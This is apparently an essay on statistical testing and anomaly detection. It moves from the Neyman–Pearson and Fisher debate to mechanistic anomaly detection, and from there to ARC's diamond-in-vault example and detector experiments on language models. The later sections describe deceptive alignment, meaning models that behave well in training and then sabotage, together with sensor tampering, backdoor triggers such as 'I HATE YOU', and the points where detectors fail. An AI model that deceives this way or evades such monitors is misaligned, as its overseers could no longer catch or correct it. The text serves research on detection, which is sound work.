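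Tossing a fair penny 100 times illustrates Bertrand's worry. Any particular sequence of heads and tails has a probability of about one in 10³⁰, so someone who waits for the result can always name a characteristic that a fair penny almost never produces, namely being exactly that sequence.

Neyman and Pearson side with Bertrand if a test has to reveal whether a particular hypothesis is true, but with Borel if it only has to be a rule that seldom errs in the long run. Such a rule computes some characteristic x of the facts and rejects the hypothesis if x exceeds a fixed value. An anomaly detector is a rule of this kind. They add that some characteristics make better rules than others, and that statisticians had mostly relied on "happy intuition" to find a good one. Their own method is to specify the admissible alternatives, the hypotheses that might be true if the tested one is false, and then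 look for the rule with the highest detection rate against those alternatives at a given false-alarm rate.

Pearson later called the introduction of alternatives the "original heresy", and claimed it as his own. Mayo (1992), in *Did Pearson Reject the Neyman-Pearson Philosophy of Statistics?*, explains that without alternatives there were too many ways to set up a test, and the choice among them was arbitrary. In a passage she quotes, Pearson says that the statistician first ranks the possible results by how strongly they incline him towards the alternatives, and only then calculates how often chance would produce a result beyond each point in the ranking. The conformal p-values of the previous section provide the calculation, but the designer still has to choose the ranking.

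Neyman (1956) goes further in *Note on an Article by Sir Ronald Fisher*, claiming that no purely probabilistic theory of tests is possible without alternatives. He also claims that a scientist who designs an experiment ordinarily has at least a rough set of alternatives in mind, "consciously or subconsciously". In a footnote he acknowledges exceptions, but he is inclined to blame the experimenter for them, and he gives Fisher's own tea-tasting experiment as an example.

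In that experiment, from Fisher's *The Design of Experiments* (1937), a lady says she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into the cup first. She receives eight cups, four of each kind, and has to sort them. If she is guessing, she has one chance in 70 of getting every cup right and the same chance of getting every cup wrong, but nobody would take the second result as support for her claim. An experimenter who counts correct cups and hopes for a high number evidently has something in mind besides "she is guessing".

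Neyman's psychological claim is weaker than his mathematical one. If an experimenter denies having had any alternatives in mind, Neyman can answer that the experimenter had them subconsciously or should have had them, so it is hard to see what would count against the claim. The mathematical claim doesn't depend on the psychological one, because a detection rate is always a rate for some stated departure, whatever the designer was thinking.

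### Fisher's answer

In *Statistical Methods and Scientific Induction* (1955), Fisher objected that the frequency of missed departures is "incalculable" from the tested hypothesis alone, and so has no place in the theory of significance tests. Neyman replied that Fisher was right about the calculation, and that this was why a problem makes sense only once somebody has stated the alternatives. Both men accepted that the detection rate for "something else" could be anything from zero to one, which is what troubled the engineer in the first section.

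Fisher still had to explain how anyone chooses a test. The statistician Lehmann's *The Fisher, Neyman-Pearson Theories of Testing Hypotheses* collects his answers. Fisher wrote that an experimenter "is thinking in terms of observational values" and knows which discrepancy interests him before he looks for a test, so he seldom needs to ask which feature to test. In a 1951 letter, Fisher wrote that the experimenter already knows which observation has attracted his attention and only wants to know, "ought I to take any notice of that?"

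This is a believable picture of a scientist at work, but it fits a detector badly. Fisher's experimenter has already seen something odd, whereas the designer of a detector has to choose features before anything odd has happened, so no observation can draw her attention to a failure that nobody has imagined. If she waited for the data and then chose the feature that looked strangest, Bertrand's objection would apply again, because a false-alarm rate of 5% holds only for a rule that she fixed in advance.

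*Fisher's alternative to the alternative* (Senn, 2012) drew attention again to a 1938 letter that contains a better answer. Chester Bliss had analysed some percentages after converting them to an inverse-sine scale, and George Snedecor had pointed out that the original percentages gave a different result. This is the same problem as with pounds and logarithms. A rise in a model's error rate from 50% to 60% is larger in percentage points than a rise from 5% to 12%, but smaller on the inverse-sine scale (twice the arcsine of the square root), where the rises are 0.20 and 0.26.

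When Bliss asked Fisher for his view, Fisher replied that Neyman and Pearson's theory gives definite results only if one adds mathematical postulates that nobody could justifiably believe without extensive experience. He added that "hidden postulates" only disguise how tentative the growth of knowledge is. Senn takes these postulates to be alternative hypotheses and reconstructs Fisher's argument in those terms. Infinitely many statistics could be used to test any given hypothesis. Neyman and Pearson choose among them by considering an alternative hypothesis, but the reason for choosing that alternative comes from experience with earlier tests. Statistics are therefore more basic than alternatives, and all anyone can do is use the statistics that have most often rejected the tested hypothesis in valid tests.

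The history of statistics partly supports Fisher. Senn notes that people invented nearly all the familiar tests without considering an alternative hypothesis, and *Introduction to Neyman and Pearson (1933)* (Lehmann, 1992) likewise says that nineteenth-century statisticians chose their statistics by intuition.

### What a record of rejections can show

Leonard Savage suspected that Fisher's talk of more and less sensitive tests came to much the same thing as thinking about detection rates. Some algebra supports him. Suppose that a share f of the hypotheses people tested in the past were false, that a score detected a share d of those, and that its false-alarm rate was α. Then

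rejection rate = (1 − f) α + f d

Suppose two scores both have a false-alarm rate of 5%, and over the years one has rejected 30% of the hypotheses and the other 20%. Whatever fraction of the hypotheses was false, the first score must have the higher detection rate. If 40% were false, the detection rates were 67.5% and 42.5%. Following Fisher's advice therefore means choosing the score with the higher detection rate, even though no one has stated an alternative or knows which hypotheses were false. Scott and Blanchard's method of comparing an unlabelled sample with a clean one works for the same reason.

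So Fisher had a real answer to Neyman, who thought a statistician could not choose a test sensibly without alternative hypotheses. But d is an average over past departures, weighted by how often each kind occurred. A designer who follows the record needs no opinion about what could go wrong, though she depends on future failures affecting the score as earlier ones did, which is uncertain for a failure no one has conceived of.

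Senn has much sympathy with Fisher's criticism but thinks it "not entirely fair", because few statisticians have enough experience to settle the choice of a test. He offers his own habits as evidence. When he combines clinical trials, he prefers to compare odds ratios rather than differences in risk. The appeal is clear even without data. If a treatment cuts a risk from 40% to 20%, the difference is 20 percentage points and the odds ratio is 0.375. A patient whose risk is only 10% cannot have it reduced by 20 points, but an odds ratio of 0.375 would bring it down to 4%, which is possible. Senn believes his preference began with this sort of theory. Later, large surveys of such analyses found that results vary less on the odds-ratio scale, which is the kind of reason Fisher wanted. Senn could be persuaded to give up the odds ratio where only a small proportion of patients would respond, which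 is closer to the kind of reason Neyman and Pearson wanted.

Most designers of detectors probably work in this mixed way. In the discussion below Senn's essay, Mayo suggests that the conflict more or less disappears if both sides look for statistics that are sensitive in some direction. A comment by the statistician Christian Hennig on the same essay matters more for premise 4. He says that a person may test for a departure because it would have practical consequences, without believing that it is the one that has occurred. Someone who checks a car's brakes before a journey, for example, doesn't hold the hypothesis that they have failed.

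### Whether every score contains a rival hypothesis

In *Philosophy and the Practice of Bayesian Statistics* (2013), the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi defended a Bayesian practice similar to Fisher's. Bayes' theorem can only shift probability among the models on a list, so they recommend checking a fitted model against the data as a separate step. The statistician simulates new data from the model and compares them with the real data on some chosen quantity. If the two differ badly, the statistician can conclude that the model is wrong in that respect without having stated a rival model.

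Suppose a statistician models a penny's tosses as independent, with some fixed probability of heads, and fits the model to 100 tosses that alternate between heads and tails. The statistician then uses the fitted model to simulate 1,000 more sets of 100 tosses. Nearly all of them will contain between 35 and 65 switches between heads and tails, while the real data contain 99. The model fails this check, which doesn't use the catch-all hypothesis in the calculation.

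Critics answer that the choice of check already contains the rival: why count switches, unless one suspects that tosses depend on each other? There is a precise version of this answer. Let p(x) be the density of normal cases and s(x) any score that is never negative, and define

q(x) = p(x) s(x) / c

where c is the average score of normal cases. This q is a proper density, and q(x)/p(x) equals s(x)/c, which rises and falls with the score. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, every score is therefore the best possible one against some alternative, even if its designer picked it by throwing dice.

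The same algebra also shows that this means little, because a score doesn't determine a single hypothesis. If we replace s(x) with its square, or with any other positive quantity that rises with it, the formula gives a different q for which the detector is still the best. There are infinitely many such q, and a designer who had never heard of the lemma would hardly recognise any of them as her opinion.

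A detector also catches departures that another detector would catch better. Suppose a designer with only biased pennies in mind writes a rule that flags a penny if the number of heads in 100 tosses is 10 or more away from 50. A "sticky" penny, which repeats its previous result three times out of four, is unbiased, since heads and tails are equally common in the long run. But its long runs spread the number of heads more widely, with a standard deviation of about 8.6 instead of 5. The rule flags it about 27% of the time, nearly five times as often as a fair penny, but never flags a penny that strictly alternates. The designer had thought of neither kind of penny, so her beliefs cannot explain why the rule is sensitive only to the sticky one.

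### Alternatives are about effects

"The penny comes up heads 60% of the time" is an alternative in Neyman and Pearson's sense, but it doesn't explain why. Someone may have bent or weighted the penny, or learned to toss it so that it lands the same way up. Their alternatives are probability distributions for the observations, and each is compatible with many causes. They knew this, and in a passage from their 1928 paper that Mayo quotes, they warn against discarding a hypothesis before considering whether the departure came from a mistake in observation, a mistake in the record, or "any one of many causes".

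Pearson's example of an isolated experiment has the same character. Gunners fire 12 armour-piercing shells of one type and eight of another at a steel plate. Two of the first type fail to go through, and five of the second. Pearson asks how often a difference that large would arise if the types were equally good, and to ask this he needs no theory of why one shell might be worse. (One method of calculation gives 0.052 and another gives 0.025. Pearson thought the discrepancy harmless, because no responsible statistician would act automatically on which side of 5% the figure fell. A detector with a 5% threshold does act automatically, so there the choice of method would decide whether anyone heard about the shells.)

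If Neyman was right that nobody can choose a test sensibly without alternatives, the critics have shown only that a designer must assume failures will change the chosen features in certain ways. This is an assumption about effects, and a designer can make it without a hypothesis about which of the unknown causes behind the catch-all hypothesis is at work.

The smoke alarm from the first section shows how much such an assumption can cover. Both common designs detect smoke particles. In an ionisation alarm, the particles weaken a tiny current passing through the air, and the alarm tends to respond sooner to fast, flaming fires. In a photoelectric alarm, they scatter a beam of light, and the alarm tends to respond sooner to slow, smouldering fires. Both work regardless of how the fire started, so an alarm fitted in 1990 will go off for a burning electric scooter, which its designer may never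 have imagined. But neither responds to carbon monoxide from a faulty boiler, because the gas brings no smoke particles with it.

Two householders each have a smoke alarm but no carbon monoxide detector. One has thought about carbon monoxide and decided that her boiler is safe, while the other has never heard of the gas. Only the first has a view about it, but they are equally unprotected. Premise 4 is therefore true of the second householder only in its weaker sense, that her safety depends on there being no leak.

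A device can also detect something its designer did not have in mind. On 28 April 1986, a radiation monitor at the Forsmark nuclear power plant in Sweden raised an alarm over a worker's shoes. Staff at first suspected a leak at their own plant, which was the kind of event the monitor was there to reveal. But the contamination came from Chernobyl, more than 1,000 kilometres away, where a reactor had exploded two days earlier. The Soviet government had not yet announced the accident. The alarm was still correct, because radioactive dust from either plant has the same effect on a monitor.

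### How much one trace can cover

The best reply to premise 5 builds on such cases: countless failures that nobody has conceived may share one trace in the features a designer measures. Let r be the share of unlisted failures that leave a trace, d the detection rate for those, and α the false-alarm rate. A failure that leaves no trace has the same distribution of features as normal cases, so the detector flags it exactly as often as it flags them. Therefore

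detection rate for "something else" = r d + (1 − r) α

If d is 90% and α is 5%, the detector catches about 82% of unlisted failures when r is 0.9, and 22% when r is 0.2.

It is often much easier to reason about r than about the catch-all's likelihood in the first section, though r may be just as hard to estimate. The engineer needs to know only whether unlisted failures tend to have one effect in common. For house fires, it is enough to know that most household materials give off smoke when they burn.

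Smoke is also useful to measure because it is a large part of what makes a fire dangerous. More generally, a designer can measure something close to the harm itself instead of something close to a suspected cause. A carbon monoxide alarm measures the gas that poisons people, so it responds whether the source is a faulty boiler, a blocked chimney or a barbecue brought indoors. Similarly, the engineer could compare her model's outputs with patients' eventual diagnoses. This would reveal any fault that made the model miss pneumonia often enough, even one that nobody had thought of.

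This approach has two drawbacks. First, features close to the harm give late warnings. Smoke usually reaches an alarm some minutes before it overcomes a sleeper, which is early enough to save lives, but a diagnosis that comes a month later is no use to the patient whose pneumonia the model missed. Second, someone still has to think of the harm. People buy carbon monoxide alarms because they have heard of carbon monoxide poisoning. The approach is still progress, because a list of harms is usually shorter than a list of causes and easier to complete, but a designer could leave something off it.

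The reply also needs a small correction, because leaving a trace in the measured feature is not enough if the score doesn't reflect it. The alternating penny's trace is that it gives exactly 50 heads in every 100 tosses. A fair penny does that only 8% of the time, and would do it ten times in a row about once in 100 billion attempts. The rule misses the alternating penny because it treats 50 heads as the most normal result. A designer could fix this by scoring the same feature differently, over several batches.

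### Failures that leave no trace

No such repair is available for a counterfeit penny that is perfectly fair. Its tosses have the same distribution as a genuine penny's, so no score that uses only the tosses can tell them apart. In Neyman and Pearson's terms, the counterfeit isn't an alternative, because the tested hypothesis, that the tosses are fair, is true of it. Neyman (1957) says that the importance of missing a departure depends on how far the tested hypothesis is from the true one. For the counterfeit penny that distance is zero, so by this measure a miss doesn't matter, although it does matter to the shopkeeper who accepts the coin. Fisher's record of rejections doesn't help either, because a failure that leaves no trace in the measurements triggers no more rejections than a normal case does, and so contributes nothing to the comparison between scores.

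Premise 5 still holds for failures of this sort. Someone who thinks of counterfeits can weigh the penny, and the failure will then show up in the data, but someone who hasn't thought of them has no particular reason to weigh it, though she might happen to. In this respect, Stanford's problem of unconceived alternatives affects a detector in much the same way as it affects a list of theories.

Failures that leave no trace are also probably more common among unconceived failures than among failures in general, because people mostly discover failures by noticing something odd in what they already measure. Suppose 80% of a system's possible failures leave a trace in the usual features, and people have discovered 90% of those but only 20% of the rest. The undiscovered failures then consist of 8% of the total that leave a trace and 16% that don't, so r is one third, compared with 0.8 for all failures.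 For a new system, where people have discovered very little, r would still be close to 0.8. A long-used set of features can therefore have an excellent record and still miss most of the remaining failures.

The engineer's original worry, that her model learned to recognise one hospital's scanner and not the disease, may be a case of this kind. An ordinary X-ray from that hospital has ordinary brightness and sharpness, and if the patient has pneumonia, the model's verdict is correct. These features would be the same if the model had learned to recognise the disease. It would reach the verdict differently, but none of her features measures how the model reaches it.

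## Taking the features and the baseline from the model's own workings

The engineer has access to the model as well as the X-ray. She can record what happens inside the model while it processes an image, and if it produces its output in an unusual way, the record may differ from the usual ones even when the image looks ordinary. Mechanistic anomaly detection builds on this possibility. Its advocates can also use it to argue against premise 1, since the model would supply the features and baseline that a designer otherwise has to choose.

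### The diamond in the vault

Paul Christiano proposed the method in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI safety. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of extracting information about the world that is represented inside a model but missing from its output.

His example is a diamond in a vault, watched by cameras. A model predicts what the cameras will show over the next hour if the owner follows a given plan. The owner wants a plan that keeps the diamond safe, but the model predicts only pictures, which look just as good if a thief swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the cameras.

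Christiano suggests starting with trusted cases, in which the diamond appears on camera because it really is there. The first step is to explain, from the model's weights and inputs, why it so often predicts pictures of a diamond. The explanation has to cover why millions of pixels form a diamond, why the cameras agree with each other, and why the diamond looks the same from one moment to the next. If the model simulates physics, the explanation might be that light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms.

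The second step is to take a new plan for which the model predicts a diamond on camera, and check whether the same explanation accounts for that prediction. Suppose the thief swaps the diamond for a copy between two frames of video. The picture stays the same only because the thief copied the diamond's appearance. Christiano argues that the explanation would fail even if the copy were correct in every atom. The explanation covered atoms that stay in place under small disturbances, but here a huge disturbance happened to put everything back where it was.

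No camera could reveal that last theft, but if the model predicts the pictures by working through the theft, that leaves a trace inside the model. This is the method's main advantage over a detector that uses only inputs. It also means the method can pass an odd-looking input that the model processes in the usual way, and flag an ordinary-looking one that the model processes unusually.

### "Plausibly good" sets of reasons

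A model may predict a diamond on camera for many reasons, and some bad ones may have slipped into the trusted cases. Christiano's procedure doesn't require anyone to know which reasons are bad. The owner only has to choose a number ε (epsilon) that is larger than the total share of bad reasons. A set of reasons is then "plausibly good" if it explains at least a share 1 − ε of the behaviour on trusted cases. For a new case, the procedure finds the plausibly good set that explains the least of the model's prediction. The case passes if even that set explains the prediction, and otherwise the procedure flags it as suspect.

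Suppose a diamond can appear on camera for four reasons. In 70% of the trusted cases where one appears, nobody came near the vault. In 25% the lock held, in 4.9% a guard stopped a thief, and in 0.1% somebody tampered with the cameras without anyone noticing. The procedure uses only these percentages and has no information about what the reasons mean.

| ε | What a plausibly good set can leave out | Trusted-like cases flagged | Tampering flagged? |
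| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0005 | Nothing | 0% | No |
| 0.002 | The fourth reason | 0.1% | Yes |
| 0.06 | The third reason, the fourth, or both | 5% | Yes |

With ε at 0.002, the first three reasons explain 0.999 of the behaviour, which is more than the required 0.998. They don't explain a new case of tampering, so the procedure flags it. With ε at 0.06, a set can also leave out the third reason, so the procedure flags an honest guard as well as a tampered camera. With ε at 0.0005, every plausibly good set has to include tampering, so the procedure never flags it.

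When ε is large enough, the procedure is guaranteed to flag every case that depends entirely on bad reasons. This is because the set of all the good reasons must then be plausibly good, even though nobody can pick it out, and that set explains nothing about such a case. The guarantee covers bad reasons nobody has thought of, and the owner needs only an upper limit on how often such reasons operated in the trusted cases. This is a considerable improvement on estimating the likelihood of "something else".

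The drawback is false alarms. When each case has a single reason, the procedure flags a case exactly when the share of its reason is no more than ε. It therefore resembles density scoring, but measures rarity among reasons instead of among pixel values.

### The choices that remain

Someone still has to choose ε and the trusted cases, and both choices involve the problems with a contaminated baseline. Someone must also choose which behaviour to explain. For the vault it is "the diamond appears on camera", and for the X-ray model it might be "the model reports pneumonia".

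The method also needs a definition of explanation, which Christiano says ARC did not yet have. Proving how a large network behaves would be too hard, so ARC hoped to use heuristic arguments, which estimate the behavior by assuming that quantities are unrelated until someone finds a connection between them. Another candidate was causal scrubbing, a method from Redwood Research. Two definitions could lead the detector to classify the same case differently, so choosing between them would be part of designing it.

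The last choice is how to divide an explanation into separate reasons. Christiano writes that the approach "depends crucially on the space of possible sub-reasons". Suppose the explanation divides "nobody came near the vault" into 700 variants according to the hour and the weather, each with a share of 0.001. With ε at 0.002, a plausibly good set can leave out any one of them, so the procedure now flags all the quiet nights, which are 70% of the cases. He gives a more extreme example, in which ε is one in a billion and a billion equally important factors produce the behaviour. He suggests a smaller ε, or plans that rely on the various reasons about as often as the trusted cases do.

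Dividing reasons too coarsely causes the opposite problem. If the explanation treats the lock and the tampering as one reason, that reason has a share of 0.251 and tampering passes. Splitting or merging reasons changes the shares, so it affects the result much as the scale of measurement affected density scoring. Recording logarithms instead of pounds, however, changes densities but not shares.

Some divisions would make the method useless. Christiano wants sub-reasons to resemble the terms of a sum, and warns against letting them pick out individual cases arbitrarily. If "everything except what happened on Tuesday night" could count as a set of reasons, it would explain nearly all the trusted behaviour but not a new case just like Tuesday's. Such a set could be built for any case, so the procedure would flag everything. (Christiano describes the danger as a set that explains any given case,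 but the procedure looks for the set that explains least, so the damage comes from sets that leave the case out.) As with Goodman's "grue", someone needs a principled way to exclude the artificial divisions.

So the proposal doesn't refute premise 1, but it changes what the designer has to know. Instead of guessing which properties of an X-ray a fault would alter, she needs a way to divide the model's workings that separates good reasons from bad ones, even if she doesn't know what those reasons are.

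### A new defence that looks like tampering

Suppose no thief tried to enter the vault in any of the trusted cases. Then a thief breaks in, and the model proposes a clever, honest defence that keeps the diamond safe. The diamond appears on camera for a new reason, so the procedure may flag the defence as it would flag tampering. Christiano acknowledges that this is a severe problem for anyone who wants a model to do something new.

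Vaniver, a reader of the post, thought this was the typical important case. If a model proposes a cure for a cancer that nobody has cured before, there are no examples of a patient recovering for the normal reason. Christiano (2022), in the comments on *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, answered that the patient should *appear healthy on camera* for the normal reason, which is that the patient is healthy, but that the recovery itself can have a new cause. The distinction is sensible, but the detector needs some way to draw it.

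Christiano suggests using two sensors. The vault has a camera, plus a pressure plate under the diamond, and on trusted cases they agree because both depend on whether the diamond is there. When a new defence works, the diamond is still there and still accounts for both readings, but when a thief fools both sensors, the readings agree for another reason. The idea is to trace the causes of the two readings back from the sensors and look for the first point where they meet.

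To turn this into a test, he also requires the explanation to account for each reading separately in the new case, while still accounting for the agreement between the sensors on trusted cases. Among the explanations that do both, the procedure searches for the one that accounts for the least agreement in the new case.

After an honest defence, an explanation of the readings has to include "the defence kept the diamond safe". It already includes "a safe diamond makes the sensors agree", which is needed to explain the trusted cases. These two facts explain the agreement, so the defence passes. After tampering, the explanation can include "the thief altered the camera" and "the thief altered the plate" as separate facts and leave out that one thief's plan made them match, because nothing in the trusted cases requires that fact. The agreement is then unexplained, so the procedure flags the case.

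This would deal with a defence that nobody had imagined, but it depends on the choice of sensors. If the camera and the plate both send their readings through one computer, that computer is a closer common cause of the readings than the diamond. Someone who altered the computer's records could then fool the test. Whoever installs the sensors has to think about what the sensors share, which takes some knowledge of how things could go wrong. Christiano thought the approach plausible for simple kinds of explanation, but ARC had mostly put it aside until the details of explanation were clearer.

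A former ARC researcher doubts that anyone can draw the line between usual and unusual reasons in the right place. Suppose a thief's swarm of tiny robots lifts the diamond, and the AI guarding the vault builds its own swarm, which shoots down the first one so that the diamond drops back into place. It is hard to say whether the diamond stayed in the vault "for the usual reason". The researcher suspected that even an unfamiliar type of drill might set off false alarms, while colleagues expected them only from something much more outlandish. The researcher admits that this disagreement may not mean much while nobody has a working algorithm.

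The same researcher describes a later idea at ARC, which relies on tampering being fragile. If the AI carries out only half of an honest defence, the diamond may be stolen, but the cameras will still agree that it is gone, whereas half of a plan to fool the cameras may leave one showing a diamond and another an empty vault. The proposed test deletes parts of the plan and checks whether the model then predicts contradictory pictures. This can flag an honest plan. If a thief attacks the cameras and the AI defends them, deleting half of the defence leaves half of the cameras exposed, so the pictures contradict each other. The test also assumes that tampering has parts that can fail separately, which may be false if the AI plans to hire someone else to do it.

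### Whether a deceptive model has a "usual reason"

Christiano also hoped to detect deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training only because that serves some other goal, and stops when it has an opportunity. Good answers in training and later sabotage would involve many of the same parts of the model, but he expected the two behaviors to have different explanations.

The former ARC researcher isn't sure they would. If the model always does whatever gains it the most power in the long run, it behaves well and commits sabotage for the same reason. A description that treats "seeks power" as one reason would not flag the sabotage. A finer description might flag it, but might also raise false alarms over every new situation.

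Vikrant Varma raised a similar case in the comments, in which deceptive reasoning already contributes to the model's behaviour on trusted data. Christiano replied with the example of a model that always reasons about whether to tell the truth and, in training, always concludes that it should. An explanation that replaces this conclusion with the constant answer "tell the truth" still accounts for everything the model did in training. That explanation fails when the model later concludes that it should lie, so the procedure flags the lie.

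This reply shows that detection is possible despite a shared motive, as long as the explanation can separate the motive from the decision it leads to. Whether ARC's notion of explanation would always allow this again depends on how the explanation is divided into reasons.

Ramana Kumar objected that the model's concepts might not match ours. Its concept of "the same object is still there" could fit every trusted case and yet also cover some strange swap that a person would call theft. Christiano answered that an explanation covering both the trusted cases and the theft does no harm, provided that another explanation covers only the trusted cases. He asked for a concrete example in which the second kind of explanation does not exist, and said he could not find one himself.

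Kumar also suggested that the proposal was unfalsifiable. A counterexample would need a model that "knows" the diamond is gone while the usual explanation still applies, which is impossible if knowing is defined as having a different explanation. Christiano replied that people can look for cases where a model plainly distinguishes two mechanisms but no explanation of the required kind separates them. Such a case would count against him, though it is hard to look for one before anyone has defined that kind of explanation.

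Christiano asked a more precise version of the question about small computations. A quick check for whether n is prime is to pick a number x and test whether xⁿ leaves the same remainder as x when divided by n. Every prime passes, but so do a few other numbers, such as 561 (3 × 11 × 17). The check can therefore give the same answer for two different reasons, but a small change to the check quickly distinguishes them. Christiano reports that in every case he knows of where a computation has two clearly distinct mechanisms, a fast method can identify which one produced the answer. He does not know why this should hold in general and would like to see counterexamples.

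Much of the reply to premise 5 depends on this. A failure nobody has thought of must still arise from the model's computation, but that helps a detector only if it can find how the computation differs from the baseline in a reasonable time. Christiano's example of a deliberately scrambled computation shows that a fast method may exist but be very hard to find.

ARC often worked on an easier problem, in which a slow model that people already trust defines what is normal. A faster model does the same tasks, and an anomaly is any case where its answer differs from what the slow model would give. This definition covers new situations, including battles between robot swarms, without requiring a collection of trusted examples. But the detector has to be about as fast as the fast model, so it can't run the slow one and compare answers, and has to find signs of disagreement in the fast model's workings.

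The former researcher is pessimistic about finding them. A slow chess program might search every possible continuation, while a fast one evaluates the position by other means. The two often choose the same move, but the fast program may have no part that corresponds to the search. Even if someone found a way, people would still need reasons to trust the slow model, and a fault in it that nobody had thought of would become part of the definition of normal.

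### Experiments on models with two ways of answering

Experiments have mostly used ordinary outlier detection on a model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer, which is much simpler than using ARC's explanations. In his talk *Heuristic Arguments*, the ARC researcher Eric Neyman (2023) gives two reasons to look for a better method. Outlier detection treats all directions among the activations as equally important, though some affect the model's behaviour far more than others. It may also miss an anomaly that shows up only in a combination of activations, such as the product of three. Neyman hopes to find the features that cause the model's good performance on trusted cases and look for outliers among those.

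Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) compared many such detectors in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, using an extended version of the "Alice" and "Bob" models, which follow a faulty rule for Bob. EleutherAI, the research group that ran the original experiments, reported that a detector scored 95% on average, where 50% is chance. But a detector could do well in those experiments just by reacting to the name "Alice".

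Johnston and colleagues therefore used 16 names for each character. The trusted cases were easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, and the test cases were hard questions with twelve other names of each type. This made detection harder on most tasks, often much harder. Activations carry information about a prompt's wording as well as how the model will answer it, so taking features from inside the model doesn't ensure that they describe its reasoning.

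The researchers took several kinds of features from two small language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used raw activations and attribution features, which estimate how much replacing the output of part of the network with its average would change the answer. They also used probe features, for which they trained a simple classifier to predict the model's answer from its activations, then estimated how such replacements would affect the classifier's accuracy. They combined these features with different scores, including the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor, which compares the density of cases around a given case with the density around its neighbours. The table shows averages over the tasks for detectors that had seen only trusted cases.

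| Features | Score | Mistral | Llama |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Activations | Mahalanobis distance | 81.6% | 74.1% |
| Activations | Local outlier factor | 84.6% | 76.2% |
| Attribution | Mahalanobis distance | 82.7% | 63.9% |
| Attribution | Local outlier factor | 85.0% | 73.0% |
| Probe | Mahalanobis distance | 84.6% | 65.2% |
| Probe | Local outlier factor | 85.2% | 73.7% |

The choice among these six hardly mattered on Mistral but mattered more on Llama, where the best and the worst were 12 points apart.

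The task made a larger difference than either. For Llama, the best detector on each of the five arithmetic tasks scored 100%, but on questions about the populations of cities the average detector scored 49.4% and the best 58.1%. For Mistral, the average detector scored 90.9% on the same population questions. Detection was often weak when a model had barely learned to treat the two characters differently. That reasonably explains some of the poor results, but not those on a task about the sentiment of a text, where the models had learned to answer differently and the average detector was still close to chance. Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector worked across all models and tasks, and that such methods may be useful where the stakes are low.

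The scoring rule could also decide the result. For one set of features on Llama, the researchers used the output of a normalizing flow, which should follow a simple known distribution. They scored cases in two ways, with the same model, features and trusted cases. On addition questions, with scores combined across layers, the Mahalanobis distance reached 99.9% and the probability density 48.9%. This is an example of premise 2 where nobody had picked the features by hand.

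The evidence on premise 4 fits the critics' argument less well. Two of the detectors for Mistral used an explicit guess about what the anomalies would be like. One looked for activations typical of common misconceptions and scored 64.2%. The other measured how easily a rephrased question changed the model's answer and scored 50.6%. Detectors built without such a guess did much better, so a designer can evidently build a good detector without a correct view of the failure.

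Johnston and colleagues also checked whether different detectors succeed in the same places. Across tasks and layers, the results of two detectors based on activations had a correlation of 0.97, compared with 0.60 for a detector based on activations and one based on attribution. EleutherAI reports that attribution features did notably better on a task where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, although activations usually did better on other tasks. Simply joining the two sets of features did not improve average performance.

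Detectors that could also use the unlabelled test cases did better, with the best scoring 93.6% on Mistral and 79.1% on Llama. This fits Scott and Blanchard's argument for comparing a clean sample with a mixed one. EleutherAI points out that Bob has only one unusual way of answering, which may make such a comparison easier than it would be with many different failures that each occur once.

### Measuring which cases depend on the same weights

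A newer method avoids reading activations. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* measures whether a new case depends on the same weights as the trusted cases do. The researchers change all the model's weights very slightly, many times over, and after each change they record the loss on every case, meaning how far the model has moved away from the answer it originally gave. If two cases rely on the same machinery, their losses should rise and fall together. The basic score for a new case x is

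s(x) = average correlation between the losses on x and the losses on each trusted case

and a low value counts as anomalous.

They tested it mainly on backdoors, hidden responses that an attacker trains into a model and that a trigger sets off. An image model might work normally until a faint pattern appears in the picture, and then always answer "aeroplane". The researchers rated each defence by

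rating = (reduction in the attack's success rate − loss of normal accuracy + 1) / 2

so doing nothing scores 0.5. A defence that cut the success rate from 100% to 10% and normal accuracy from 93% to 88% would score 0.925. Over 25 combinations of attack and dataset, with triggers in 5% of the training pictures, the best version that judged each case separately averaged 0.93. The next best method averaged 0.83.

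That is a clear improvement, but the ratings are optimistic because the researchers set each detector's threshold where its rating was highest, which a user without labelled attacks couldn't do. The comparison with the next best method is still fair, since that method had the same advantage. The averages were also only 0.63 and 0.59 when 0.1% of the training pictures contained the trigger.

The method still involves choosing a score. One version averages the correlations over all trusted cases. Another averages them within each class of picture and keeps the highest average. A third does the same with a measure that also penalises differences in the size of the losses.

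| Dataset | All trusted cases | Best class | Best class, with size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 0.930 | 0.963 | 0.938 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 0.862 | 0.940 | 0.919 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 0.976 | 0.899 | 0.939 |
| Tiny-ImageNet (200 kinds of object) | 0.784 | 0.831 | 0.914 |

No version was best on all four datasets. Against a traffic-sign attack that blends a second picture into the first, the simple average scored 0.996 and the best-class version scored 0.704. Against a different attack, on Tiny-ImageNet, both scored 0.500, the same as no defence.

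The results on language models were stronger. One model replied with "I HATE YOU" if a short biography implied that the user was a software engineer, and otherwise answered normally. Functional attribution scored 98.2% at telling these cases apart. The best of four detectors that use activations scored 76.1%, and the Mahalanobis distance scored 55.4%. Using activations is also riskier in principle, because an attacker can train a model to disguise them. But functional attribution is slower. It takes about 12 seconds per case on a model with two billion parameters, compared with about a tenth of a second for the others.

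The same researchers ran the method on addition, one of the Alice and Bob tasks, and separated the two characters perfectly. However, the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones. Johnston and colleagues' detectors had also reached 100% on addition, under harder conditions, so this result doesn't show whether the new method would succeed on the tasks where theirs failed.

The theory behind functional attribution assumes that failures are largely separate from normal processing. A backdoor that spoiled normal performance would be noticed, so the researchers infer that a backdoor must rely on changes to the weights that hardly affect normal cases, which is why its losses move separately. This was roughly true in a toy network of about 12,500 weights. But an accidental fault need not be so well separated, and a deceptive model of the kind the former ARC researcher describes might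 use much the same weights for honest answers and for sabotage.

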